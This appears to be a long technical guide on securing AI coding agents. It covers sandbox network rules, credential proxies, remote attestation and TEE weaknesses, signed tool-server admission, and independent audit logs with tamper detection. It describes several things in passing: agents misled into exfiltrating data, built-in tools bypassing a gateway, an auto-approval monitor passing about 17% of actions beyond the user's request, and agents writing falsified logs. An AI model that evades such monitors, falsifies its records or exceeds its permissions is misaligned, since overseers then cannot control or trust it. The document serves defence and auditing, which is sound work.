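Docker offers three starting network policies. Open allows all traffic. Balanced blocks traffic by default but allows common development services, including package managers, code hosts and cloud services. Locked Down blocks all traffic, even to the model provider, until the user allows it. Products differ in their defaults, and Vercel, a cloud company, gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access unless the customer changes the policy.

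Balanced is convenient, but it includes large sites where anyone can publish or receive data. Docker's August advice, as @IT reports it, is that blocking by default with a long allowlist is closer to allowing by default than it looks. For regular work, it is better to start from Locked Down and add what the project needs. The developer fixing the login bug might use these rules:

| Traffic | Rule |
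|---|---|
| Model provider | Allow, with this session's credential only |
| Company package server | Allow downloads |
| Project repository | Allow reading, and pushes to the task's branch |
| Ticket system | Allow reading and commenting on this project's tickets |
| Any other website | Ask each time |
| Pushes to the main branch, or a new destination for a credential | Ask each time |
| Addresses on the company's forbidden list | Block, even if the user approves |
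| Direct connections and lookups of unlisted names | Block |

NVIDIA wants a new approval each time a connection breaks the normal rules, not one approval that allows repeated use. Claude Code's prompt includes an option to approve a domain permanently, so one careless click can leave it open in later sessions. A company can remove that option with the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting, which blocks unlisted domains without asking. The setting is also better for unattended agents, since nobody is there to answer a prompt.

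Network rules can change during a task. Vercel suggests fetching the necessary data first, then blocking network access before running untrusted code. A coding agent could install its packages and then run the tests with the registry blocked. Packages may run scripts during installation, so the sandbox should contain no secrets at that stage.

Claude Code's domain rules for sandboxed commands do not cover its built-in tool for reading web pages. Anthropic says that tool needs its own permission rules because a misled agent could put stolen data in the URL of a page it requests.

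A token should ideally expire when the session ends. Cowork's virtual machine receives a single-session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's own login. If a service offers only long-lived keys, the proxy can fetch the key from a secrets manager when it needs it. Docker keeps a fetched key for 55 minutes by default, or can fetch it for every use. Neither setting shortens the time a stolen key works.

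Docker can also limit a secret to one sandbox, which is safer than sharing it with all of them. Running sandboxes don't receive changes to a shared secret, so the developer has to recreate them to apply the new value.

### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts with a sandbox that denied network access by default, so strict network rules don't necessarily cause more interruptions overall.

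Automatic approval can reduce the remaining permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Measurements of broken tasks are harder to find, but some failures are predictable. Docker's own command-line tool and the file-watching program Watchman do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker Sandboxes blocks UDP, which some video and voice software uses, and users cannot unblock it. When a tool fails, adding a narrow exception is usually safer than running the tool outside the sandbox. Docker's policy log helps identify what to allow because it lists each blocked host and the number of attempts. During a trial week, a team can count how many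 blocked requests were legitimate to estimate how much the restrictions would disrupt its work.

### Testing that blocked routes are blocked

An administrator should first run the following commands on an ordinary machine, where all of them should succeed. This rules out a broken test site as the reason for a later failure. The agent then runs them inside the sandbox, where only the first should succeed:

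```bash
# A listed site
curl -fsS -o /dev/null https://registry.npmjs.org/

# An unlisted site, through the proxy and then around it
curl -fsS -o /dev/null https://example.com/
curl -fsS -o /dev/null --noproxy '*' https://example.com/

# A name in a domain the tester controls
getent hosts test-4821.company-test-domain.com

# A direct message to an outside address
ping -c 1 1.1.1.1
```

The tester needs to replace the domain in the lookup command with a real one and check the log of that domain's name server. If the sandbox's query appears in the log, data can escape through lookups even if the command reported an error.

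These tests are worth repeating after a restart. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a flaw in which Docker blocked ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses, when it created a sandbox's network, but did not restore the block after Docker's background service restarted. Cloud sandboxes need separate tests because Docker does not copy local rules to them. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* recommends using both connection checks and policy logs.

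Credential tests should use a key that the tester can afford to lose:

- Print the key's environment variable inside the sandbox. It should contain only the placeholder.
- Call the approved service from inside. The call should succeed, which shows that the proxy added the real key.
- Approve a test kit, then change its destination to a server the tester controls. The software should ask for approval again, and the server should not receive the key.
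- Send a request to the approved service with a key from a second account. If the policy restricts accounts, the proxy should reject it.
- Revoke the key and repeat the call to the approved service. It should now fail.

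## Using attestation to check what a host is running

When an administrator tests a sandbox or network rule on a laptop, the laptop itself reports the result, so an attacker who controls its operating system can fake it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent running in a tampered environment can still present a correctly issued credential. Remote attestation lets another machine check the environment before handing over anything valuable. The host's hardware signs the evidence for this check with a key that the operating system cannot copy.

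### Measuring software with a chain of hashes

To measure a component is to compute its hash before it runs, much as a client does when it pins a tool's definition. A machine loads many components, so the hardware combines their hashes in a single register, using the extend rule:

```
new = H(old || H(component))
```

Here H is the hash function, `old` is the register's current value, and `||` means joining two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at r0 and the machine loads three components:

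```
r1 = H(r0 || H(boot loader))
r2 = H(r1 || H(kernel))
r3 = H(r2 || H(agent application))
```

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so r3 changes if any component changes or if the components load in a different order. Software can extend the register but cannot set it directly. Malware that starts later can therefore extend it again, but has no practical way to find an input that returns the value to r3.

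On a laptop, the register is usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force RFC 9334) notes that a TPM relies on other components to send it hashes of software rather than inspecting the software itself. Typically, firmware in read-only memory measures the boot loader before starting it, and the boot loader does the same for the kernel. The kernel can then measure the agent application, but only if someone has configured it to. Nothing measures the read-only firmware, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

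The checking machine cannot tell from the final register value which component changed, so the laptop also sends a log of the individual hashes. The checking machine recalculates the register value from this log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is complete and unaltered.

### How a host earns a credential

In the login bug example, the developer's agent needs a token for the ticket system. RFC 9334 has a name for each party involved:

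| Role in RFC 9334 | Who plays it here |
|---|---|
| Attester | The laptop, which produces the evidence |
| Verifier | A company server that judges the evidence |
| Relying party | The credential service, which decides whether to release the token |
| Endorser | The TPM's manufacturer, which vouches for the chip's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The IT department or software publisher, which supplies the approved hashes |

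The exchange then has five steps:

1. The laptop asks the credential service for a token.
2. The verifier sends the laptop a nonce, a fresh random number.
3. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the verifier informs the credential service, which releases a short-lived token.

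A laptop can also collect a signed result from the verifier and show it to several services, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to using a passport. This avoids repeating the check for each service, but the laptop's state may have changed since the verifier produced the result.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that lacked one, a Meta service that summarizes WhatsApp messages inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that Meta cannot read them. The user's phone checked the service's attestation report, but the report contained no fresh value from the phone. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then impersonated the service indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch by tying each report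 to a random value from the phone's connection.

A manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine but doesn't show that the laptop belongs to the company. An attacker could buy the same model and install the approved software. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise companies that want to admit only their own machines to also check each device's identity.

### An altered client and an altered setting

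Suppose an attacker replaces the agent application with a copy that steals login tokens, like the malicious Codex package. The kernel measures the copy before starting it, and the register ends at a different value:

```
r3' = H(r2 || H(altered application))
```

The verifier finds no approved entry for the altered application, so the credential service refuses to release the token. If the attacker edited the log to show the genuine application's hash, the verifier would calculate r3, which would not match the r3' in the signed register. Replacing the kernel with one that skips the measurement would change r2. The refusal protects the ticket system but not the files and credentials already on the laptop.

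*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system that refuses to run an agent if its model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions. The system's own monitor makes these comparisons without signatures, and they do not cover the program file, the container or the host. That is enough for a simulation, but an attacker who had altered a real host could also alter the comparisons running on it.

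Suppose the attacker adds a hook to the application's settings without changing the application itself, as the Mini Shai-Hulud malware did. If nothing measures the settings file, the register still ends at r3. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and every measurement is on the approved list, so the credential service releases the token even though the host runs the attacker's command at the start of every session.

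Trail of Bits found this kind of gap in the WhatsApp service, which loaded a file of environment variables after the measurement. Someone inside Meta could have used `LD_PRELOAD` to load malicious code into the service, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and unusual characters. The auditors also found that the measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious host could have used them to add a fake device with access to protected memory.

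For the agent host, the obvious fix is to add the settings to the chain:

```
r4 = H(r3 || H(settings))
```

Hooks, skills, instruction files and tool server lists can all redirect an agent, and developers change some of them every day. It is more practical to measure only the application and its centrally managed settings file, and to use that file to block hooks and tool servers defined anywhere else. A hook in the user's own settings would not be measured, but it would not run either. Instruction files would remain a gap, since the agent reads them as text.

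### Four checks with the same name

People use "attestation" for several checks that run in different directions:

| Check | Who provides the evidence | Who checks it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device check | A laptop | The company's network or credential service | Which measured software the laptop started |
| Attested virtual machine | A virtual machine, usually in a cloud | Whoever is about to send it data or keys | Which software image started inside a genuine TEE |
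| Signed software provenance | A software publisher | Whoever installs the software | Who built the package, and often from what source code |
| Tool server admission | A tool server's operator | The agent host | That an approved signer vouches for the server |

In a device check, the laptop must provide evidence about itself to the company. In the WhatsApp service, the user's device instead verifies the TEE while setting up the session, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The agent host can also be a cloud virtual machine, which then provides the evidence, as the laptop does.

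Signed provenance applies before anything runs. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wants developers of MCP servers to sign their code and list its components, and wants organisations to check the signatures before deploying it. A valid signature on a downloaded package doesn't show what the machine is running a month later, but it can help with attestation, because a company can take the approved hashes from packages whose signatures it has checked.

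Whether a check still works after a laptop is compromised depends on which machine runs it. An attacker who controls the laptop can skip any check the laptop runs before it accepts a package or admits a tool server. If a company server checks the laptop, the attacker has to get past a check that runs on another machine.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

A company may want its agents to use a few outside tool servers, but only certain tools on each. *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, by Alfredo Metere of the software company Enclawed, proposes a way to do this without changing any MCP message. Each server publishes a short signed document at a standard web address, giving its identity, publisher, version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted".

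The host fetches this document before it calls any tool. It already holds a list of public keys, each with the data classes that the key's owner may vouch for. The host rejects the document if the signature is missing or wrong, if the signer is unknown, expired or not allowed to vouch for that class, or if the class is too low for the task. The document can also name the web addresses where it is valid, so that an attacker can't reuse it on another server.

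Even after admitting a server, the host allows calls only to the tools on that server's permitted list and refuses any other call before it reaches the network. Google's Gmail server, for example, publishes no document for the host to check, so Enclawed relies on its own signed extension, which permits searching mail and creating drafts. If a misled agent asks to delete every message, the host refuses. The strict edition of Enclawed's software enforces these refusals, but in the open edition a failed check of a server's document only produces a warning.

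Metere reports that the software passed all 48 tests. In a larger trial, the small language model Llama 3.2 tried to get around the checks by generating 27,025 distinct tool names that resembled permitted ones, with differences such as extra spaces and lookalike letters, and 14,378 distinct forged documents. The host refused all of them, and none of the refused tool calls reached the network.

These numbers are weak evidence of how hard the system is to attack. The host accepts only exact tool names, and a model without a signing key cannot produce a valid signature however many times it tries. The trial mainly shows that the code applies its rules consistently. The smaller set of hand-built tests was arguably more useful, because it revealed that an earlier version did not check whether a document belonged to the server presenting it.

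Despite its name, the scheme does not measure the server's running code, so an admitted server can later misuse its permitted tools or change what they do. Metere leaves such changes to separate monitoring, and the document has no expiry date of its own. The design also depends on the host and its list of keys being sound. An attacker who has altered the host can switch off the check, so the scheme, like scanning, protects a sound host from bad servers.

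### What a trusted execution environment protects

A TPM can show which operating system a laptop started, but if an attacker later takes over that operating system, the TPM does not stop them from reading the agent's token in memory. A TEE is designed to prevent this.

AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the main designs, protects a whole virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hardware also detects attempts to swap, remap or replay that memory. A separate security processor on the chip measures the starting image page by page, including each page's position in memory, with a rule much like the TPM's. It then signs a report in which the virtual machine can include 64 bytes of its choice. If the virtual machine puts a hash of its connection key there, the verifier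 can check that the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE.

CoSAI sets out what this combination of TEE and attestation does for MCP clients and servers:

| Threat | Does it help? |
|---|---|
| An administrator or cloud operator tries to read the agent's data | Yes |
| An attacker controls the host's operating system, firmware or hypervisor | Yes |
| Another customer on the same machine tries to read or change the data | Yes, for data in the TEE's memory |
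| Someone starts an altered or unapproved server | Yes, if the client checks the measurements and refuses to connect |
| The software inside the TEE has a vulnerability | No |
| An attacker carries out certain physical attacks on the hardware | No |

Data on the network or on disk needs separate encryption. A hostile hypervisor can also shut down the virtual machine or starve it of resources, because SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability.

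On a desktop, the host's operating system would normally still handle the keyboard, the screen and the user's files. An attacker who controlled the operating system could not read the agent's memory, but could type instructions to the agent or give it altered documents. A TEE therefore suits an agent that gets its work over an encrypted connection better than one that works on files from a compromised machine.

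### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies software but does not show whether it is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues point out that a TEE will produce a valid report for an image with a backdoor, so the verifier has to know which measurements belong to trustworthy software. The measurement of an SEV-SNP virtual machine also normally stops at startup, so it does not cover disks the machine attaches later, code it downloads, or changes made while it runs. If a coding agent starts from an approved image and then runs `npm install`, the machine soon contains a lot of unmeasured software.

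*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this limit deliberately. Its TEE measures a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's behaviour, and then loads the developer's agent. A user can confirm that the guardrail was in place without seeing the agent's private code, but cannot tell whether that code is any good.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that measures the model, the agent's code, the policy and the user's input, and returns a signed report with the result. To save time, Omega measures only the components added since the last measurement.

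The host's state can also change right after the hardware signs the evidence, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running agent application does not change the file that the kernel measured. The company can repeat the check for every session and issue tokens that expire quickly. These measures limit how long a break-in is useful to an attacker, but they do not detect it.

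Attestation also does not show that anyone is using the agent honestly. When Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, the software was exactly what Anthropic had shipped, so its measurements would have matched. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) states that attestation proves neither that an agent is honest nor that measured software remains uncompromised. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system called AEGIS, which is meant to narrow this gap by attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do. AEGIS can reach wrong conclusions if the rules that describe the job are flawed.

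Finally, the evidence may come from a different machine than the client expects. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted web connection. These protocols establish which software is running but not where, so an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine running the same software. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's WhatsApp service was among the affected systems.

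### Keeping the approved values current

Every update to the agent application changes its hash. If the IT department is slow to add the new hash to the approved list, the verifier locks out developers who updated promptly. The verifier also keeps accepting old versions with known flaws until the department removes their hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names the freshness of the approved list as one factor in the strength of attestation evidence.

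Agent software makes this harder because it changes often. OpenClaw, with its hundreds of security advisories, is an extreme case, but a company may also have to track several operating system updates and settings files. With three approved kernels, four application versions and five settings files, there are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 valid final register values. The verifier can instead use the log of individual hashes to check each component separately against a list of 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 values.

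Birkholz and colleagues also allow approved values to be ranges or sets instead of exact matches. A verifier could accept any application version from a given release onwards if it has a trustworthy source for the version number. For Dive, the desktop host with the unsafe installation link, that would mean version 0.13.0 or later. It is sensible to add a new version's hash as soon as its signature is verified and it passes a short test, and to remove the old hash after a grace period, or immediately if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the old version.

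The TEE's own firmware needs to be checked in the same way. WhatsApp's client checked the firmware's patch level but took it from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could have faked it. Meta changed the client to read the patch level from a certificate that AMD signs.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on TEEs, including WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, then watches or manipulates the encrypted data that passes through. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current TEEs encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, which helps an attacker extract secrets. On Intel's designs, those secrets include the key that signs attestation reports.

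In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described a different kind of attack in *DDRop*. Their board discards writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data as if it were new. This let them forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the board costs less than $200, and an attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. Intel and AMD regard the attack as outside the protection they promise for their products. Intel took the same position on the earlier attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025).

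A stolen signing key endangers more than the machine it came from, because the attacker can use it to sign reports for software that is not running in a TEE at all. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip would accept these reports. Sakurai proposes that an organisation issue certificates for the chips in its own guarded buildings, so that the verifier can check that a report comes from one of them. This check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The scheme would also counter diverted connections, but it depends on the organisation keeping attackers away from its hardware.

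Some recent attacks required no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious cloud host could read the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes another flaw that let a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD issued updates for both, so a verifier can reject machines that lack them.

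Requiring a minimum patch level does not always help. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys. AMD patched the initial entry point, but Asad and colleagues explain that anyone who already has a chip's secret can sign a report that claims any patch level. A cautious verifier would stop accepting those chips for sensitive work.

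These attacks weaken TEEs, but a TEE is still better than an ordinary virtual machine, which offers no protection from a hostile host. To break a patched TEE in a guarded data centre, an attacker has to find a new flaw or get into the building.

### Testing that the verifier refuses

Trail of Bits concluded that many of the WhatsApp problems would have come to light if the developers had tested with malicious input and misbehaving components. An administrator can apply the same idea to a spare laptop and a credential for a test account. After confirming that a normal request succeeds, the administrator tries the following:

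- Replace the agent application with a harmless modified copy. The credential service should refuse the token.
- Restore the application and add a harmless hook to the user's settings. Either the service should refuse the token or the hook should not run.
- Send yesterday's evidence again. The verifier should reject it because the nonce is old.
- Install the approved software on a laptop that the company has not registered. The service should refuse it.
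- Remove the current application version from the approved list. New requests should fail, and existing tokens should stop working when they expire.
- Disconnect the verifier. The service should refuse requests until it returns.
- For a virtual machine in a TEE, start it in debug mode, which can let the host read its memory. The verifier should reject the report.

### What desktop agents can use today

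Device checks are the most practical form of attestation for a laptop, and a company can require one before it releases a credential. They usually cover the firmware and operating system. Extending them to the agent application and its managed settings takes extra work, but otherwise a laptop with a tampered agent can pass. Speed is a smaller constraint. Sakurai cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a physical TPM. That is acceptable at the start of a session, but checking before each of 100 tool calls would add 55 seconds.

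Most personal computers cannot run an agent inside a TEE. Intel has discontinued SGX on consumer processors, and TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server chips. Arm's equivalent, the Confidential Compute Architecture, could eventually protect agents on laptops and phones, but Sakurai found no production hardware for it in September 2026. Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board to measure the performance of Airlock, which puts the agent and its supervisor in separate protected virtual machines. CoSAI's advice that organisations must run MCP clients in TEEs is therefore realistic for cloud agents but not yet for agents on most laptops.

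A company with sensitive work can move the agent to an attested virtual machine in the cloud. The credential service then releases the ticket system's token only to that machine, so the token never reaches the laptop. An attacker who controls the laptop could still give the agent instructions through the developer's open session, so the token should permit no more than the task requires.

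## Auditing tool traffic from outside the host

Attestation shows which software a host loaded, but not what the agent then did. For that, an investigator needs a record of the agent's actions, which usually comes from the same application that ran the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote the entries. The other thirteen kept no such log.

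### What makes a record independent

An audit record is independent if the host does not control the collector that makes it, the collector's keys, or the stored copy. An attacker who controls the collector can leave calls out of the record. An attacker who has the keys can sign invented entries, and one who has access to the stored copy can edit or delete real ones.

Many logs are only partly independent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's commands and logs them in a folder the agent can read but not change, so a misled agent cannot alter the record. But the folder is on the host, so an attacker who controls the machine can edit it. Commercial tracing tools such as LangSmith have a similar limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that they depend on a cooperative operator, which is reasonable for debugging but not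 for investigating a compromised host.

Dai and colleagues tested how much an outside record helps detect tampering. They changed one entry in each of 115 records from coding agents and asked readers whether each record had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The researchers' sandbox had kept its own ledger of the messages between each agent application and its model. In a later test, comparing this ledger with the application's record revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

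### Where to record from

A company can record an agent's tool use in at least five places. In this table, "tool service" means the system behind a tool server, such as the ticket system in the login bug example.

| Source | What it can record | What it misses | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own log | Prompts and tool calls, including local ones | Anything the application leaves out | Anyone who controls the user's account |
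| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, with arguments and results | Built-in tools and direct connections | Whoever controls the gateway |
| Network proxy | Destination, time and size of connections, and their contents if it decrypts them | Activity that stays on the machine | Whoever controls the proxy |
| Kernel-level trace | Files opened, programs started and connections made by any process | The reason for an action, and what happens on remote servers | Whoever controls the operating system |
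| Tool service's records | Requests that reached the service, from any machine | Everything the agent does elsewhere | Whoever controls the service |

A gateway or proxy on a separate machine can meet the definition of independence, and so can the tool service. A kernel-level trace meets it only in part. If the trace sends each event to another machine immediately, an attacker cannot take back the events already sent. But an attacker who takes over the operating system can stop or falsify the trace from then on.

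Forever Security's attack on Claude Code shows why one source of records is not enough. The attack changed a setting so that the model's traffic went to the researchers' server. A gateway for tool calls would have recorded nothing unusual, while a network proxy would have logged connections to an unfamiliar address. Once the researchers had the login token, they could use it from another computer, and only the model provider's records would show that.

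A record also needs enough detail to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls this fidelity and distinguishes it from coverage, which is whether the action appears in the log at all. A log that lists a database query without its arguments or results has coverage but poor fidelity. Docker's policy log had the same flaw, because it recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a developer's key.

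### Calls that outside records miss

Calls to local tool servers are the largest gap in auditing a laptop from outside. Messages over stdio never cross the network, so a network device cannot record them. If a local server reads a private key, no traffic leaves the laptop until something sends the key out. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends moving tool servers to company infrastructure behind a gateway and allowing only specially reviewed ones to run locally. A company could instead wrap each local server in a program that copies its messages to an outside collector, but an attacker who controls the user's account could remove the wrapper.

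Agents can also bypass a gateway without an attacker's help. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected two agent applications to a gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Kodathala recommends disabling built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. That is hard for a coding agent, which does most of its work through its built-in tools, so a company also needs a kernel-level trace to follow that work.

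For remote services, the company can prevent such detours by adding the credential at the gateway, so that a direct call has no valid token. But this makes the gateway a single point of failure. The company has to decide whether to let calls continue when the gateway breaks down, which leaves a gap in the record, or block them, which stops the agent's work.

Encryption also hides the contents of traffic from an outside auditor, and proxies that decrypt it introduce security risks. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes* (Poh, Divakaran and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of commercial products of this kind, which found that nearly all of them weakened the security of the connection and five had severe vulnerabilities.

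A tool on the host can read the text before it is encrypted. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) do this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. AgentLoupe attaches to the functions that common encryption libraries use to send and receive data. It copies the text and links it to the system calls that follow, so an investigator can trace a command back to the prompt behind it. It keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured record, and a program with its own encryption code could avoid the functions it watches.

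### When both ends of a connection collude

Poh and colleagues explain that traffic inspection normally requires at least one end of the connection to be honest. If an attacker controls both the laptop and the server it contacts, the two machines can agree on a secret key and encrypt the stolen files before sending them through an ordinary encrypted connection. A proxy that removes the outer encryption gets only more encrypted data.

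The proxy can still record the destination, time and amount of data, and refuse connections to unlisted servers. If the attacker sends calls to an honest service instead, that service can decrypt and record them. An audit therefore reveals more about misuse of the company's ticket system than about data sent to an attacker's server.

Poh and colleagues describe EndBox, a design that tolerates dishonesty at both ends by inspecting traffic inside a TEE on the user's machine. It relies on Intel's SGX, so most new laptops cannot run it.

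### Reconciling three records

Suppose a company compares three logs of the calls that a developer's agent made to the ticket system in one day. The host's log contains 40 calls, the gateway's log contains 43, and the ticket system's log contains 45.

| Gap | Harmless explanations | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway has 3 more calls than the host | The application crashed before saving an entry, or does not log automatic retries | An attacker deleted entries, or another program on the laptop used the host's access |
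| The ticket system has 2 more calls than the gateway | Another approved application uses the same account, or one tool call produces two requests | Someone used a copied token, or an altered client went around the gateway |

Comparing only the totals can miss differences. If only 38 of the host's 40 entries match calls at the gateway, the host's log is missing 5 of the gateway's 43 calls and contains 2 that the gateway never received. Those two could be failed connections or fabricated entries. The company therefore has to match individual calls in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger.

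Blocked calls also affect the comparison. If the gateway refused 4 of its 43 calls, it forwarded only 39, so at least 6 of the ticket system's 45 requests need another explanation.

Tool calls are easiest to match across the three systems if all three record the same identifier for each call. Without one, an investigator can compare the tool name, the arguments and the time, but repeated calls may be hard to tell apart. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it with the result. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a call that appears in OpenClaw's logs but not in the session transcript can suggest that someone tampered with the transcript.

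A mismatch alone does not prove tampering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its log in normal operation. When the model requested several tools in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The calls never ran, but an investigator comparing the two logs would find them in the model provider's and not in SWE-agent's. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* treats unmatched entries as signs of hidden or fabricated actions, but that inference is too strong unless the investigator has ruled out ordinary faults.

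Checking that a log contains the expected tools is a weak substitute for a second record. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs. A search for required tool names detected the deletions in the 24 runs where the task required a tool, but missed them in the 24 where tools were optional. The study also compared the altered records with a second set, but the same process produced both sets, so the experiment did not test an independent observer.

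### Protecting the record with a hash chain

A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. The collector computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

```
h(i) = H(h(i−1) || event)
```

As in attestation, H is the hash function and `||` joins two values. If an attacker changes entry 17 in the gateway's log of 43 calls, its hash h(17) no longer matches the entry. If the attacker corrects h(17), then h(18) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

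The hash function is public, though, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all 27 hashes from h(17) to h(43) and produce a consistent chain. Deleting the last three entries is simpler, because the first 40 still form a valid chain. To detect either change, an investigator needs a copy of h(43) that the attacker could not reach. Kodathala acknowledges the same limit in aiAuthZ's log, where a complete rewrite is detectable only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere.

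The collector should regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system. If it does this every ten minutes, an attacker who takes over the log can still rewrite up to ten minutes of entries without contradicting the stored hash, but sending them more often shortens that period.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, outside the control of whoever runs the agent. This may help organisations that do not trust one another's records. Within one company, a server run by different administrators is simpler and usually sufficient.

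A hash chain doesn't ensure that an entry is true when the collector first writes it. Dai and colleagues gave the coding agent aider a hash chain and made the agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A hash chain is therefore useful mainly when the collector is already independent.

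### What the ACE study measured

Even an accurate record is of little use if nobody can find the attack in it. In their ACE study, the source of the scanner comparison described earlier, King and colleagues tested which kinds of record help most in finding attacks. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions covering 17 kinds of attack, along with ordinary work on the same tools.

Each session ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a new Docker container. The researchers used `strace`, a Linux program that logs system calls, to trace the agent and every process it started. It logged 15 types of system call, with an average of about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also saved the agent's transcript and the list of tools the servers offered.

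They then gave detectors three views of each session. The application view contained the user's prompt, the tool list and the transcript, the kernel view contained the system calls, and the combined view contained both. For the simpler detectors, they reduced each session to 86 numbers, 29 from the application and 57 from the kernel. These numbers count things such as programs started and addresses contacted, so renaming a file doesn't help an attacker.

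The researchers measured each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack session a higher score than a randomly chosen session without a successful attack. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To test detectors on unfamiliar attacks, they divided the attacks into seven families, trained on six and tested on the one left out. They repeated this for each family and averaged the results:

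| Detector | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model trained further on ACE | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco, a monitoring tool with its default rules | Not applicable | 0.572 | Not applicable |

Adding application evidence raised XGBoost's score from 0.750 to 0.850, and the combined view was best for seven of the ten trained or prompted detectors. But the highest score, 0.922, came from Llama using the kernel view alone, and adding application evidence lowered its score. Falco's default rules scored close to chance, probably because they were written for ordinary servers rather than coding agents.

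The application view and the kernel view reveal different attacks. In silent exfiltration, a tampered tool reads a credential and writes it to a log while appearing to work normally, and neither action appears in the transcript. Across the ten detectors, the average AUROC for this attack was 0.586 with the application view and 0.976 with the kernel view. In retrieval injection, a document the agent looks up manipulates the text the agent produces but causes little unusual activity on the machine. The average for this attack was 0.906 with the application view and 0.703 with the kernel view. The detectors had trained on the same types of attack used in the tests, so these averages are probably higher than they would be for unfamiliar attacks.

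Neither view helps with a tool that returns false information, or with messages hidden in spaces or in the timing between calls.

### How far the ACE results apply

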